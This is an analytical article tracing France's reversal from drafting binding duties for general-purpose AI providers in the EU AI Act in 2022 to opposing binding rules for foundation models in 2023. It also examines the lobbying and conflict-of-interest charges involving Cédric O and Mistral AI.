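# France's change of position on general-purpose AI rules in the EU AI Act

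## What France proposed in 2022

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. For much of the time in between, lawmakers argued over AI systems that have no single purpose, especially large language models. France changed its position during this debate. In May 2022, while it chaired the talks among member states and Cédric O was its digital minister, France drafted the first text that put binding duties on the companies behind these systems. In November 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the models these systems run on.

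The difficulty arises because the Act regulates AI by intended use. It bans a few uses, attaches its main duties to a list of "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and imposes few or no duties on the rest. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and places it on the EU market under its own name. This works well enough for a tool built to rank job applicants, but a language model has no particular intended use. One customer may use it to write advertising copy, another to build a helpline chatbot, and a third as part of an applicant-ranking tool, and the company that trained it may never know about these uses.

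In the summer of 2022, Williams noted in *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI* that the Commission's first draft did not mention general-purpose AI. The burden therefore seemed to fall on the businesses that bought a model and put it to high-risk use. Legal experts asked how those businesses could vouch for a model they had bought from someone else and barely controlled.

### Who writes a Council draft

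The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, must both agree on a law of this kind. Each first works out its own position, which the Council calls a "general approach". Their negotiators then meet the Commission behind closed doors, in talks called trilogues, to settle the final text.

The presidency of the Council passes to a new country every six months. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021, France in the first half of 2022 and Czechia in the second. The country holding the presidency drafts a "compromise text", collects comments from the other member states and rewrites the text until enough of them find it acceptable.

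Czech officials left an unusually clear record of how a Council presidency revises a draft law. Shortly before their presidency began, they circulated the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which asked member states to choose from numbered answers to four open questions, none of them about general-purpose AI. In their September draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), they reported that they had written the options that "gained the widest support" into the version that followed the options paper. A text drafted this way is better evidence of what member states wanted than of what the presidency wanted.

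The French presidency likewise took into account written comments and drafting suggestions from the other delegations, according to its progress report of 16 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The May 2022 text is therefore weak evidence of what the French government itself wanted. It is still some evidence, because the presidency drafts the text and decides which comments to follow, and it would be odd for it to volunteer a scheme that its own ministers found intolerable.

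A national position paper would be better evidence, and governments did write them. In October 2022, for example, Belgium set out its wishes on general-purpose AI in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a table of comments on the Czech draft. France had submitted its own comments in autumn 2021, before it took over the Council presidency. They appear in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), which collects the views of 17 member states. Among other things, France asked for an explicit exemption for national security and for wording to keep prisons out of the definition of publicly accessible spaces. The next such table, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) of February, has comments from 21 member states but none from France, which then held the presidency, so it records no separate French view on general-purpose AI.

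### The Slovenian exemption

France inherited a draft that took the opposite approach. On 29 November 2021, after 18 member states had sent in comments, the Slovenian presidency circulated the first partial compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It contained a new Article 52a on general-purpose AI. Under the accompanying recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law), such systems had no "intended purpose" in the Act's sense. The Act's main duties depend on intended purpose, so they would not apply to these systems. Selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any requirement, whether or not the system was open source.

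The proposal moved these duties downstream. Anyone who put a general-purpose system on the market under their own name for a high-risk purpose, or built one into a high-risk product, would legally become the provider, even if they had not changed the model. In the applicant-ranking case, the recruitment-software company would be responsible for training data it had never seen.

Google had asked for something similar. It wanted a separate class of "deployers" to carry the main burden, and offered only to give them information. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Williams that the Slovenians had "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers".

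### The French text of 13 May 2022

France responded with Council document 9029/22, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), which replaced Article 52a with three new articles, 4a to 4c. In plain-text copies, Article 52a can appear to remain in force because it is printed below the new articles without the strikethrough that marks its deletion. The presidency's introduction makes the deletion clear, and Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) confirms it.

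The proposal defines a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions". Its examples include translating text, answering questions, detecting patterns, recognising speech or images, and generating audio or video. The definition applies whether or not the system is released as open source. It is broad enough to cover language models but also plain speech-to-text engines, which are very different from the systems at issue in the later dispute over foundation models.

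Under Article 4a, general-purpose systems are subject only to the requirements listed in Article 4b, the Act's bans (Article 5) and its transparency rules for such things as chatbots (Article 52). This applies even when the provider supplies only a pre-trained model and leaves the fine-tuning, the further training for a particular task, to the customer. Without that clause, a company could have argued that it was selling a component rather than a system.

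The substance is in Article 4b. It covers any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Here the drafters found a way round the problem that the Slovenians had treated as fatal: wherever a requirement refers to intended purpose, Article 4b substitutes possible high-risk use. From the requirements for high-risk systems France then took over these:

- Article 9, risk management
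- Article 10, the quality and governance of training data
- Article 11, technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years
- Article 13 in part, information and instructions for users
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

It left out Article 12, on automatic logging, and Article 14, on human oversight.

Providers would check their own compliance, with no outside body involved. They would compare their technical documentation with the requirements, then verify that their design process and their monitoring after release matched that documentation. They would not have to take the usual first step of checking their quality-management system. Providers would also have to cooperate with companies that build high-risk products on their systems and give them the information they need to comply, while protecting trade secrets and intellectual property "as appropriate".

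In another part of the redraft, the presidency capped fines for non-compliance by economic operators at €20 million or, for companies, 4% of annual worldwide turnover, Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, French Presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable*. The ceiling for small firms and start-ups was 3%.

Article 4c exempts a provider from Article 4b if it explicitly rules out all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion must be in good faith, and it fails if the provider has "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learns of "statistically significant trends of market misuse" must take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse. How many companies could use the exemption would have depended on how strictly regulators read good faith. A strict reading would make it narrow, because the maker of a language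 model with customers in every industry could hardly claim to have no reason to expect misuse. If regulators were more lenient, a provider could avoid most of the scheme by adding a paragraph to its terms of use.

The other exemption is in Article 55a(3), under which the requirements and obligations of Article 4b "shall not apply to micro, small and medium-sized enterprises". This exemption was unconditional, so a small company with a general-purpose model owed nothing under Article 4b, however capable the model. The French presidency's other concessions to small firms were more limited. They included lower fines, simpler documentation and, for the very smallest, no duty to run a quality-management system, but a small company with a high-risk product still had to meet the requirements for high-risk products.

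### Two companies, one model

Suppose the French text had become law, and a large corporation and a start-up with 22 employees each released a language model of the same quality. A recruitment-software firm wants to build its applicant-ranking tool on one of these models.

| | Large company, high-risk uses allowed | Large company, high-risk uses excluded in good faith | 22-person start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
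| Risk management, data governance, documentation, accuracy and security | Owes all of it | Owes none | Owes none |
| Self-assessment and declaration of conformity | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Information for the recruitment firm | Must supply it, trade secrets aside | No duty, and the firm may not use the model for hiring | No duty |
| Bans and transparency rules (Articles 5 and 52) | Apply | Apply | Apply |

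The recruitment firm must meet all the high-risk duties whichever model it picks. It has a legal right to information from the large company that allows high-risk uses, but it can only ask the start-up for help. A recital encouraged all general-purpose providers to cooperate with their customers, but recitals create no duties on their own. The French text therefore largely kept the Slovenian arrangement for models from small companies, while abolishing it for everyone else. The start-up would not be exempt if it sold its own applicant-ranking tool, because it would then be the provider of a high-risk system.

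All this assumes that the start-up counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise. Article 55a defines microenterprises by reference to Commission Recommendation 2003/361, which contains the EU's standard definition, and the exemption for general-purpose systems presumably relied on the same one. Twenty-two employees suggest a small company, but the definition also covers finances and ownership, so a 22-person firm with a big corporate shareholder could in principle lose the exemption.

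### Reception

Most critics of the Slovenian draft preferred France's but wanted it to go further. Edwards told Williams it was "a big improvement" but said its protection for trade secrets could leave little of the duty to share information. Edwards also objected that omitting Article 14 left human oversight to downstream companies that "can't do much about" it on their own. Brando Benifei, one of the two members steering the Act through the Parliament, wanted every requirement to apply to general-purpose systems. He objected that France's draft applied only some of them, let companies assess themselves, and exempted small and medium-sized firms.

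Just before the French text appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, set out its own proposal in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The institute defined general-purpose AI by what a system can do, whereas France defined it by what the provider intends. Under the institute's proposal, providers would have to assess foreseeable misuse and register their systems in an EU database, and an independent body would check compliance before release.

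The institute based much of its case on the effect on small businesses. Citing ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, it argued that an exemption for general-purpose systems would push the whole cost of compliance onto downstream European firms, which might find the job too heavy or technically impossible. It described the systems' original creators as "almost exclusively large multinational companies headquartered in the US or China". That premise helps explain the politics of 2022, because as long as the model makers were foreign giants and the Europeans were their customers, regulating the model makers also protected small European companies. Exempting small model makers must have seemed a small concession, because there were so few of them.

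Industry objected to the draft's reach. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of the trade association DigitalEurope, told Williams that most customers would never use a general-purpose system for anything high-risk, and asked whether they should go through all the requirements anyway. Bonefeld-Dahl cited estimates of €100,000 to €300,000 to make one piece of AI software compliant. The objection has some force against Article 4b, which applied to whatever a system might be used for, but less against the package as a whole, because Article 4c exempted providers willing to forgo the high-risk market.

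### From the Czech revision to the general approach

The Czech presidency's draft of 23 September 2022 kept the French articles but no longer applied the high-risk requirements directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first have to carry out a detailed impact assessment and then adopt an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation, specifying how the requirements should apply, taking into account technical feasibility and the state of the market. Until then, providers would presumably have had little concrete to comply with.

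Other Czech changes made it harder for providers to avoid obligations. Misuse no longer had to reach a "statistically significant" level before a provider had to act. According to the Council of the EU document, the presidency also reworded the small-company exemption to stop larger companies from getting round the rules through small "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Ownership therefore mattered more than under the French wording for a start-up with a large corporate backer.

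Some comments on this version sought stricter rules and others looser ones. Belgium, supporting Danish proposals, asked for general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses to be registered in the EU database, and for the Commission to have an 18-month deadline to set rules on sharing information. In October, the U.S. government sent the Commission and officials in some EU capitals a non-paper, an informal position paper that governments circulate during negotiations. *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) sought a broader exemption for general-purpose AI, according to Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*. On 30 November, the employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) said in a statement on the nearly finished text that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

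Ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December 2022. It kept the French draft's principle that certain high-risk requirements would extend to general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses. According to the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), it also kept the Czech delay, under which an implementing act would specify how the requirements applied, after a consultation and an impact assessment. The Council announced "limited and clearly specified derogations" for smaller companies. It would take this position into trilogues once the Parliament had adopted its own.

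## How Paris came to oppose binding rules in 2023

Member states adopted the general approach of December 2022 unanimously (Le Grip, 2023, *L'harmonisation des règles concernant l'intelligence artificielle*), so it is better evidence of the French government's own view than the May draft. France no longer held the presidency, so it had no compromise to broker and could have opposed the rules on general-purpose AI, but it accepted them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the adoption, and over the following year the models behind such chatbots became one of the main subjects of dispute in the negotiations.

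### The first objections

In spring 2023 Jean-Noël Barrot, Cédric O's successor as digital minister, described the coming law to French legislators entirely in terms of how AI is used. The law would ban some uses, require transparency declarations and audits for others, and allow the rest, he told deputies in an exchange published on 5 April in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*. When the Senate debated generative AI on 12 April, Barrot answered "Oui, assurément" (yes, certainly) to the question of whether it should be regulated, according to the official minutes, Sénat (2023). He wanted people always to be able to tell a human from a machine, and said the draft did not fully cover some subjects, including copyright and personal data. Senator Cyril Pellevat asked what position the government would defend in Europe, but Barrot did not say in his reply.

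Barrot did not object to rules on models that day, but this is weak evidence that he favoured them, because the European Parliament had not yet adopted any.

The Senate was more explicit in its resolution of 9 May, *Résolution européenne relative à la proposition de règlement* (Sénat, 2023). It asked the EU to place specific obligations on providers of general-purpose AI systems, because use of these systems was growing and they could create risks. The Senate also wanted outside bodies to assess AI systems as a general rule, whereas the French draft of 2022 had let general-purpose providers assess themselves. The European Commission (2023) replied in July that the Council had already taken a position on such systems in its general approach. A Senate resolution does not bind the government, but this one shows that the idea behind the 2022 draft still had support in Paris.

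On 14 June the European Parliament adopted its own position, with a new Article 28b on "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The duties applied whatever the risk category of the final use, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*, an open letter in *Le Monde* by Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) with eleven other signatories, summarised the text as requiring developers to prevent and reduce risks, document their models well enough for other companies to build on them, and submit them to independent experts for testing before release and regularly afterwards.

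Before Parliament voted on this position, Barrot told Politico that it was "excessive" and might prevent European companies from building systems like ChatGPT, according to AI Business' *France*. The article has no date, but it refers to the vote as upcoming and mentions OpenAI's threat to leave Europe, which the company made and withdrew in late May. Barrot's remark therefore dates from late May or the first half of June, and is probably the government's earliest objection to rules on models.

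The first objection with a firm date came on 15 June at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. In a panel discussion recorded as VivaTech's *Digital Sovereignty*, Barrot complained that Parliament wanted to put generative models under the same constraints as AI for the most sensitive uses, whatever the models were used for. He said this was "going too far" and that France would "push back" against what Parliament had added to "the version that we adopted last December". So in June France was still defending that version, the Council's general approach. The Council's text itself extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, which Barrot did not mention when he summarised it on stage.

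President Emmanuel Macron had spoken at the same fair the day before. He called for "smart" rules that would not impede companies' growth, but also complained that Europe was "regulating too slowly", according to Corbet's *France's Macron wants to boost AI* (2023). Arthur Mensch, head of the new French start-up Mistral AI, asked the first question and warned that Parliament's discussions carried "a strong risk that regulation will hamper innovation". Macron answered for 16 minutes, beginning with investment, according to French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023). He announced €500 million to "create champions", in the words of AFP's *Macron demands French AI 'champions'* (2023). The French government's announcement, *France 2030 : Emmanuel Macron annonce un effort sans précédent* (2023), assigned that sum to between five and ten research and training centres.

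Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister, shared responsibility for the file. In early June Barrot told deputies that he, the prime minister and Le Maire were seeking a "juste équilibre" (fair balance) between protecting citizens and encouraging innovation. In the same reply, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, he ruled out leaving the technology to powerful private interests on which Europe would depend.

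### The tiered plan and the breakdown

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, tried to broker a deal between the Council and Parliament. After a trilogue on 24 October, the two seemed close to agreeing on a tiered plan, with some duties for all foundation models and more for the most powerful ones. This meant Parliament gave up its demand that the same rules apply to every model.

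According to Taylor Wessing, the Spanish draft of 5 November would have required all providers of foundation models to document what their models could and could not do, and to show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. A provider that licensed a general-purpose system to a customer for high-risk use would have to give that customer the information needed to comply. Nobody had yet settled which models counted as the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to define them within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself.

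The plan collapsed four days later, at a technical meeting on 9 November, when several member states opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because they saw nothing left to discuss. France led the opposition and then gained German and Italian support, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Taylor Wessing attributed the three governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies, but that claim needs separate evidence.

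French politicians close to the government did not yet all agree. On 15 November, Constance Le Grip, a deputy from Macron's party, told the National Assembly's European affairs committee that rules on foundation models should rest on proven risks, and that excessive constraints so early in the chain could stop a European industry from emerging. This matched the government's line. But Le Grip also wanted lighter duties for start-ups than for the technology giants, and said of the Act as a whole that self-regulation could not have given companies a single, secure legal framework. The committee's opinion, the Assemblée nationale's *Avis politique sur le règlement établissant des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), also favoured criteria that took account of company size. It welcomed the progress in the trilogues and hoped for a deal by the end of the year.

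### The non-paper of 18 November

Three days later the French, German and Italian governments circulated their joint position, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such" because the risks lie in the application. They therefore distinguished foundation models from the general-purpose systems built on them, and considered regulating the systems compatible with a risk-based law. They opposed "un-tested norms" for the models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime.

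The codes could follow the principles from the G7's Hiroshima process and the approach of Article 69 of the draft Act, which dealt with voluntary codes. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments gave examples of what a card might include, based on existing industry practice: the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

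An AI governance body "could" help to write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. After an observation period of unspecified length, the EU could create a sanctions system if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and left reported breaches uncorrected. An analysis and an impact assessment would have to come first.

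It is hard to tell how binding the proposal would have been. The governments called the model card "the mandatory element" but attached no legal consequence to leaving it out. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, citing Reuters, described the rules as voluntary and binding only on companies that signed up. According to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023), the three countries wanted the rules on conduct and transparency to bind everyone. *Will the AI Act help or hinder Europe's catch-up*, an analysis from the French think tank IRIS, criticized the three countries' "confusing terms".

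The three governments also rejected the two-tier approach outright, which left Spain's plan without the support of the EU's three largest member states. A Parliament official told Euractiv that this was "a declaration of war". Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called it a "U-turn".

On 19 November, a day after the non-paper, the Commission offered a compromise. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and adopted the model cards the three governments had proposed, but made them a legal obligation. It also kept the tiers, with extra monitoring duties for models that posed a systemic risk, measured at first by the computing power involved. Codes of practice would help providers comply. According to Taylor Wessing, the text did not mention sanctions. Negotiators discussed it on 21 November and had a trilogue scheduled for 6 December.

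### The 2022 draft and the non-paper compared

| | French presidency draft, May 2022 | Joint non-paper, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Providers of general-purpose systems that may serve high-risk uses, even if they supply only a pre-trained model | Developers of all foundation models |
| Duties | Risk management, data governance, documentation, accuracy and security, information for customers | A published model card and a code of conduct |
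| Small companies | Exempt from these duties | Same code as large companies |
| Checks | The provider assesses itself | A governance body could check model cards |
| Penalties | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, with a lower ceiling for small firms | None at first |

The clearest reversal concerns companies that supply only a model. The 2022 draft would have bound them by law, while the non-paper left room for binding rules on a finished product such as a chatbot but not on the model underneath. The recruitment firm that builds an applicant-ranking tool on a large company's model would have had a legal right to the information it needed under the 2022 draft, if the large company allowed high-risk uses. Under the non-paper, the firm would have had a model card, and could have reported the company to a governance body if the card was missing.

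Other parts of the French position changed less. Both texts tied legal duties to how a system is used, although the 2022 draft also counted possible uses. Neither provided for an outside assessment before release. France's concern for European companies also dated back to at least February 2022, when O presented the presidency's digital priorities to a European Parliament committee. The French were then worried that home-grown AI systems might be squeezed out of the market, according to Agence Europe's *AI, French Presidency of EU Council wants to avoid risk*.

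Under the non-paper, a start-up that France's 2022 draft exempted would have had to provide a model card. Compared with that draft, the non-paper eased requirements for large providers, most of them American. Start-ups did gain relative to Parliament's text and the Spanish plan. France could have tried to protect them by asking for its old exemption back, but it instead opposed binding rules for models of any size. One possible reason is that an exemption for small firms is of limited use to a company that intends to become large.

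### The argument over models and uses

ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported on 29 November that Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, had called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy. Barrot had also said at VivaTech in June that "there is no contradiction between regulation and innovation." The two sides instead disagreed about which companies should carry the duties.

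The government mainly argued that a model's danger depends on how it is used. Barrot contrasted AI in health care and transport, where lives are at stake, with AI in video games. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that Europe needed to "regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to compete at the top, according to The Decoder. This argument has some merit, because a developer cannot foresee every product that others will build on its model, and a duty to manage the risks of all of them would be either impossible to meet or very vague.

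Critics replied that some defects originate in the model itself. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) argued that security gaps, poor performance or discriminatory bias can spread from one model into many applications, and that the three governments would leave the cost to thousands of small firms and public agencies downstream. Bengio and colleagues added that foundation models are notoriously unreliable and that even their designers do not understand exactly how they work. A company that only buys access to a model is even less able to understand it, because it neither chose the training data nor ran the training.

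The critics have the stronger argument on this point, and the non-paper itself supports them. It asked developers to publish bias studies and red-teaming results for each model, which makes sense only if some of the relevant facts are about the model itself. This justifies requiring developers to test and document what only they can, while leaving responsibility for the risks of a particular use with whoever chooses that use. It does not justify every duty that Parliament wanted to impose.

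The complaint about "un-tested norms" was fairer. Parliament's article was five months old, and the Spanish draft created a category of most powerful models without defining which models belonged to it. Writing fines into law before anyone knows how to measure compliance can go badly. But the G7 code that the three governments preferred was only weeks old, so it was hardly better tested. By the governments' own account, model cards were already common practice, so the complaint was no reason to leave them without legal force. The delay already built into the general approach would have postponed the heavier duties without abandoning them.

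The French government also wanted to avoid dependence on American companies. Barrot told Politico that Europe had to develop its own generative models within months so as not to rely on foreign ones "in the years and decades to come". The signatories of the *Le Monde* letter also feared dependence, but saw it as a reason to regulate model developers. If developers escaped the rules, they wrote, European manufacturers and small businesses would depend on the most powerful suppliers and be solely responsible for flaws in those suppliers' models. Which danger is greater depends partly on whether Europe will mostly make models or mostly buy them. In late 2023 it mostly bought them, though the government thought this could change. Taylor Wessing judged OpenAI, Meta and Google far ahead of European developers in computing resources, funding, data and talent.

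Rules could have undermined the bet if compliance took money and engineers that a young company could not spare, though neither the non-paper nor the letter gave a figure for the cost. Foreign rivals would have had to comply too, since Parliament's text applied to providers wherever they were established (Peters, 2023, *European Parliament Reaches Agreement on its Version*). The argument is also much weaker against the tiered plan, whose strictest duties would have fallen mainly on non-European companies.

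The three governments had an answer to that last point. They feared that if strict rules applied only to the biggest providers, customers would trust the smaller European ones less and buy elsewhere, The Decoder reported. This worry is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of their case because it assumes that customers value compliance with strict rules. Bengio and colleagues made the same claim without offering evidence, predicting that compliance would act as a label of trust and give European developers a competitive advantage. A government that believes customers reward compliance has a reason to let its companies opt into strict rules, but much less reason to lift those rules from everyone.

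Critics attacked the codes of conduct most sharply. Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions, and described the proposal as lofty principles that nobody outside the company would check. A letter from AI experts to the German government on 28 November warned that a weakened or failed Act would count as "a historic failure". Bareis's description is slightly overstated, since the non-paper provided for a body that could check model cards and for the publication of suspected violations. Companies that sell to banks or hospitals might well take public exposure seriously, but a company that did not care about it would have had little to fear. Under the non-paper, sanctions would apply only to breaches of transparency, so a developer could have published poor results from its security tests and gone on selling the model without risking a fine, even once a sanctions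 system existed.

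## The charges about Mistral AI and Cédric O, and the replies

In France, the claim that national AI companies pushed governments into the non-paper mostly concerns Mistral AI and Cédric O. O advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017 and became digital minister in March 2019. He left office in May 2022, within about a week of the French draft on general-purpose AI. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. Philippe Latombe, the chairman of a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence, read out this history when O testified in May 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

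Arthur Mensch told the same inquiry a day earlier that Mistral was founded on 28 April 2023. He named two researchers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, as his co-founders and did not mention O, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). O told the inquiry that he had co-founded the company.

Critics accuse O and Mistral of privileged access to the government, accuse O of a conflict of interest, and suspect Mistral of having done American companies' lobbying for them. Any one of these charges could be true without the others.

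### Access to the government

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that monitors corporate lobbying, made the fullest case about Mistral's access to policymakers, using research by Observatoire des Multinationales in France and LobbyControl in Germany. Mistral had 22 employees, and its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department, to discuss generative AI just over two months after the company was founded. Macron also invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée, the presidential palace.

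Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote on Twitter after the dinner that a point he had made led to an announcement from the very top of the state a week later. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a sign that the dinner influenced France's position on the AI Act. But the words it quotes don't identify the announcement, which could just as well have been about the €500 million for AI that June. Polu's remark is good evidence that start-up founders could reach the president and that he acted on what they told him, but weak evidence that they influenced France's position on the Act.

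In June 2023, 150 European companies signed an open letter warning that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". O launched it with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the investment fund La Famiglia. O was therefore campaigning publicly against the law within about two months of Mistral's founding, but the number of signatories shows that many other companies shared Mistral's complaint. By November, Euractiv was describing Mistral as the leader of the campaign against any rules for foundation models, with O arguing that the Act could kill the company.

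O and Mensch also sat on a committee that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had set up to advise the government on generative AI. Its other members included people from Meta, Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes. The government gave O and Mensch these seats, which are the best-documented form of access they had to it.

On 20 December 2023, shortly after negotiators had agreed on the final law, Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly said O had influenced the French position in order to weaken the European rules. She asked how a former minister with a stake in a company could sit on a committee meant to guide public policy. Barrot denied that private interests had dictated France's position. He said the government had listened to all sides and followed only the general interest. Senators laughed at this, according to the official minutes (Sénat, 2023).

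Barrot did not say whom the government had heard or when, so his reply amounts to a denial. "Dictated" is also a strong word, since a company can help write a policy without dictating it. For example, a government can decide for itself that it wants a French AI champion, then ask a candidate company what it needs.

### The conflict of interest

French law requires former ministers to ask the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) before they take paid work in a company within three years of leaving office. Corporate Europe Observatory is roughly right that the authority forbade O to lobby his former colleagues in government, but wrong that it forbade him to "own shares in tech companies".

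The relevant opinion is HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), in which the authority allowed O to set up his consultancy on these conditions:

| What O had to refrain from | Until |
|---|---|
| Working for, advising or investing in a company that he had supervised, contracted with or helped to make decisions about as minister, or one closely linked to it | Three years after his last such act |
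| Providing services to the ministry for public accounts, or approaching it | 6 July 2023 |
| Providing services to the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs, or approaching them | 20 May 2025 |
| Approaching ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office, or former aides of his and of certain other ministers who still held public posts | Three years after he stopped working with the person concerned |

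"Approaching" includes lobbying. The authority urges particular caution in the digital sector but imposes no general ban on buying technology shares. It only "suggests" that O consult it before taking a digital company as a client or buying a stake in one.

Mistral did not exist while O was a minister, so he could not have supervised it or awarded it money. By contrast, his office had dealt with Atos, the French IT group whose board he wanted to join in autumn 2022. The authority (HATVP) refused in its *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2023), because the state had granted Atos several subsidies in 2021 and O's office had given proposals and opinions on them. Morin-Desailly cited this refusal against O in the Senate, but its reasoning does not apply to Mistral, which was founded eleven months after he left office. Owning part of Mistral was therefore probably lawful under these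 conditions.

The limits on lobbying are a more serious problem for O. They covered Barrot's ministry and the economy ministry under Bruno Le Maire throughout the dispute over foundation models. If O approached either ministry for Mistral in 2023, he broke the conditions. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that he played "an outsized role" in shaping the French position, but it names no meeting between him and a ministry covered by the limits. The conditions do not mention the president or the EU institutions, so O could apparently lobby Macron or the Commission without breaking them. It is unclear whether his committee seat was compatible with the conditions, because it gave him access to the government, but on the government's own initiative.

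It is also unclear whether O should have asked the authority about Mistral. The 2022 opinion covered his consultancy only as he had described it, and required him to consult the authority again before starting any new professional activity. O could argue that Mistral was an investment and a client of a consultancy that the authority had already approved, but a critic could answer that co-founding a company is a new activity on any ordinary reading. Morin-Desailly told the Senate that O had not declared Mistral to the authority, which appears to have published no opinion on it. O knew the procedure, because he used it that autumn for two other activities. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) concerns a training company, and its *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) concerns the consultancy Artefact.

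Barrot replied in the Senate that policing former ministers was the authority's job and that everyone knew how rigorous it was. In June 2024 the authority confirmed to Electron Libre that it had opened a file on O (*The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*, 2024). A month later it cleared him to join the board of Solocal, a digital marketing company, with similar limits on lobbying (HATVP, *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024*, 2024).

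In February 2026 Latombe asked the authority's president, Jean Maïa, about a former digital minister who had become a shareholder and lobbyist for a well-known French AI company. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its conditions, and that a recent inspection plan was meant to help. The authority's review of its own work (HATVP, 2026) also lists monitoring of conditions as something to improve. Barrot's answer is therefore weak. The lack of a known sanction against O does not show that he followed the rules, though it would be unfair to treat it as a sign that he broke them.

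Corporate Europe Observatory also writes that O's Mistral shares have "reportedly earned him 23 million euros", but does not say who reported this. The claim probably goes back to French press coverage of late 2023, since Morin-Desailly was already referring to press reports of O's "spectacular" enrichment that December. "Earned" is misleading unless he sold his shares, and neither account says he did. Mistral was not listed on a stock exchange, so the figure is most likely an estimate of what his shares were worth, based on what new investors had paid for theirs. Even without a sale, O had a financial interest in Mistral's success while he argued for rules that would suit it.

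### The Microsoft deal

On 26 February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral. Mistral would train and run models in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft would offer those models to its cloud customers. A spokesperson told GeekWire that Microsoft also invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round. The timing was awkward for Mistral, which had presented itself as Europe's answer to the American giants, because the European Parliament was about to vote on the final law.

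The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already being prepared during the negotiations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's account of his reporting, people involved in the Act had noticed American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft.

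Competition authorities also looked at the deal, but their actions do not bear on who lobbied for whom. Fortune's *Microsoft's tie-up with French startup Mistral AI is getting antitrust review* (2024) reports that the EU began an antitrust review, and Gemmell's *Microsoft partnership with France's Mistral AI won't face British antitrust probe* (2024) reports that Britain decided against a probe.

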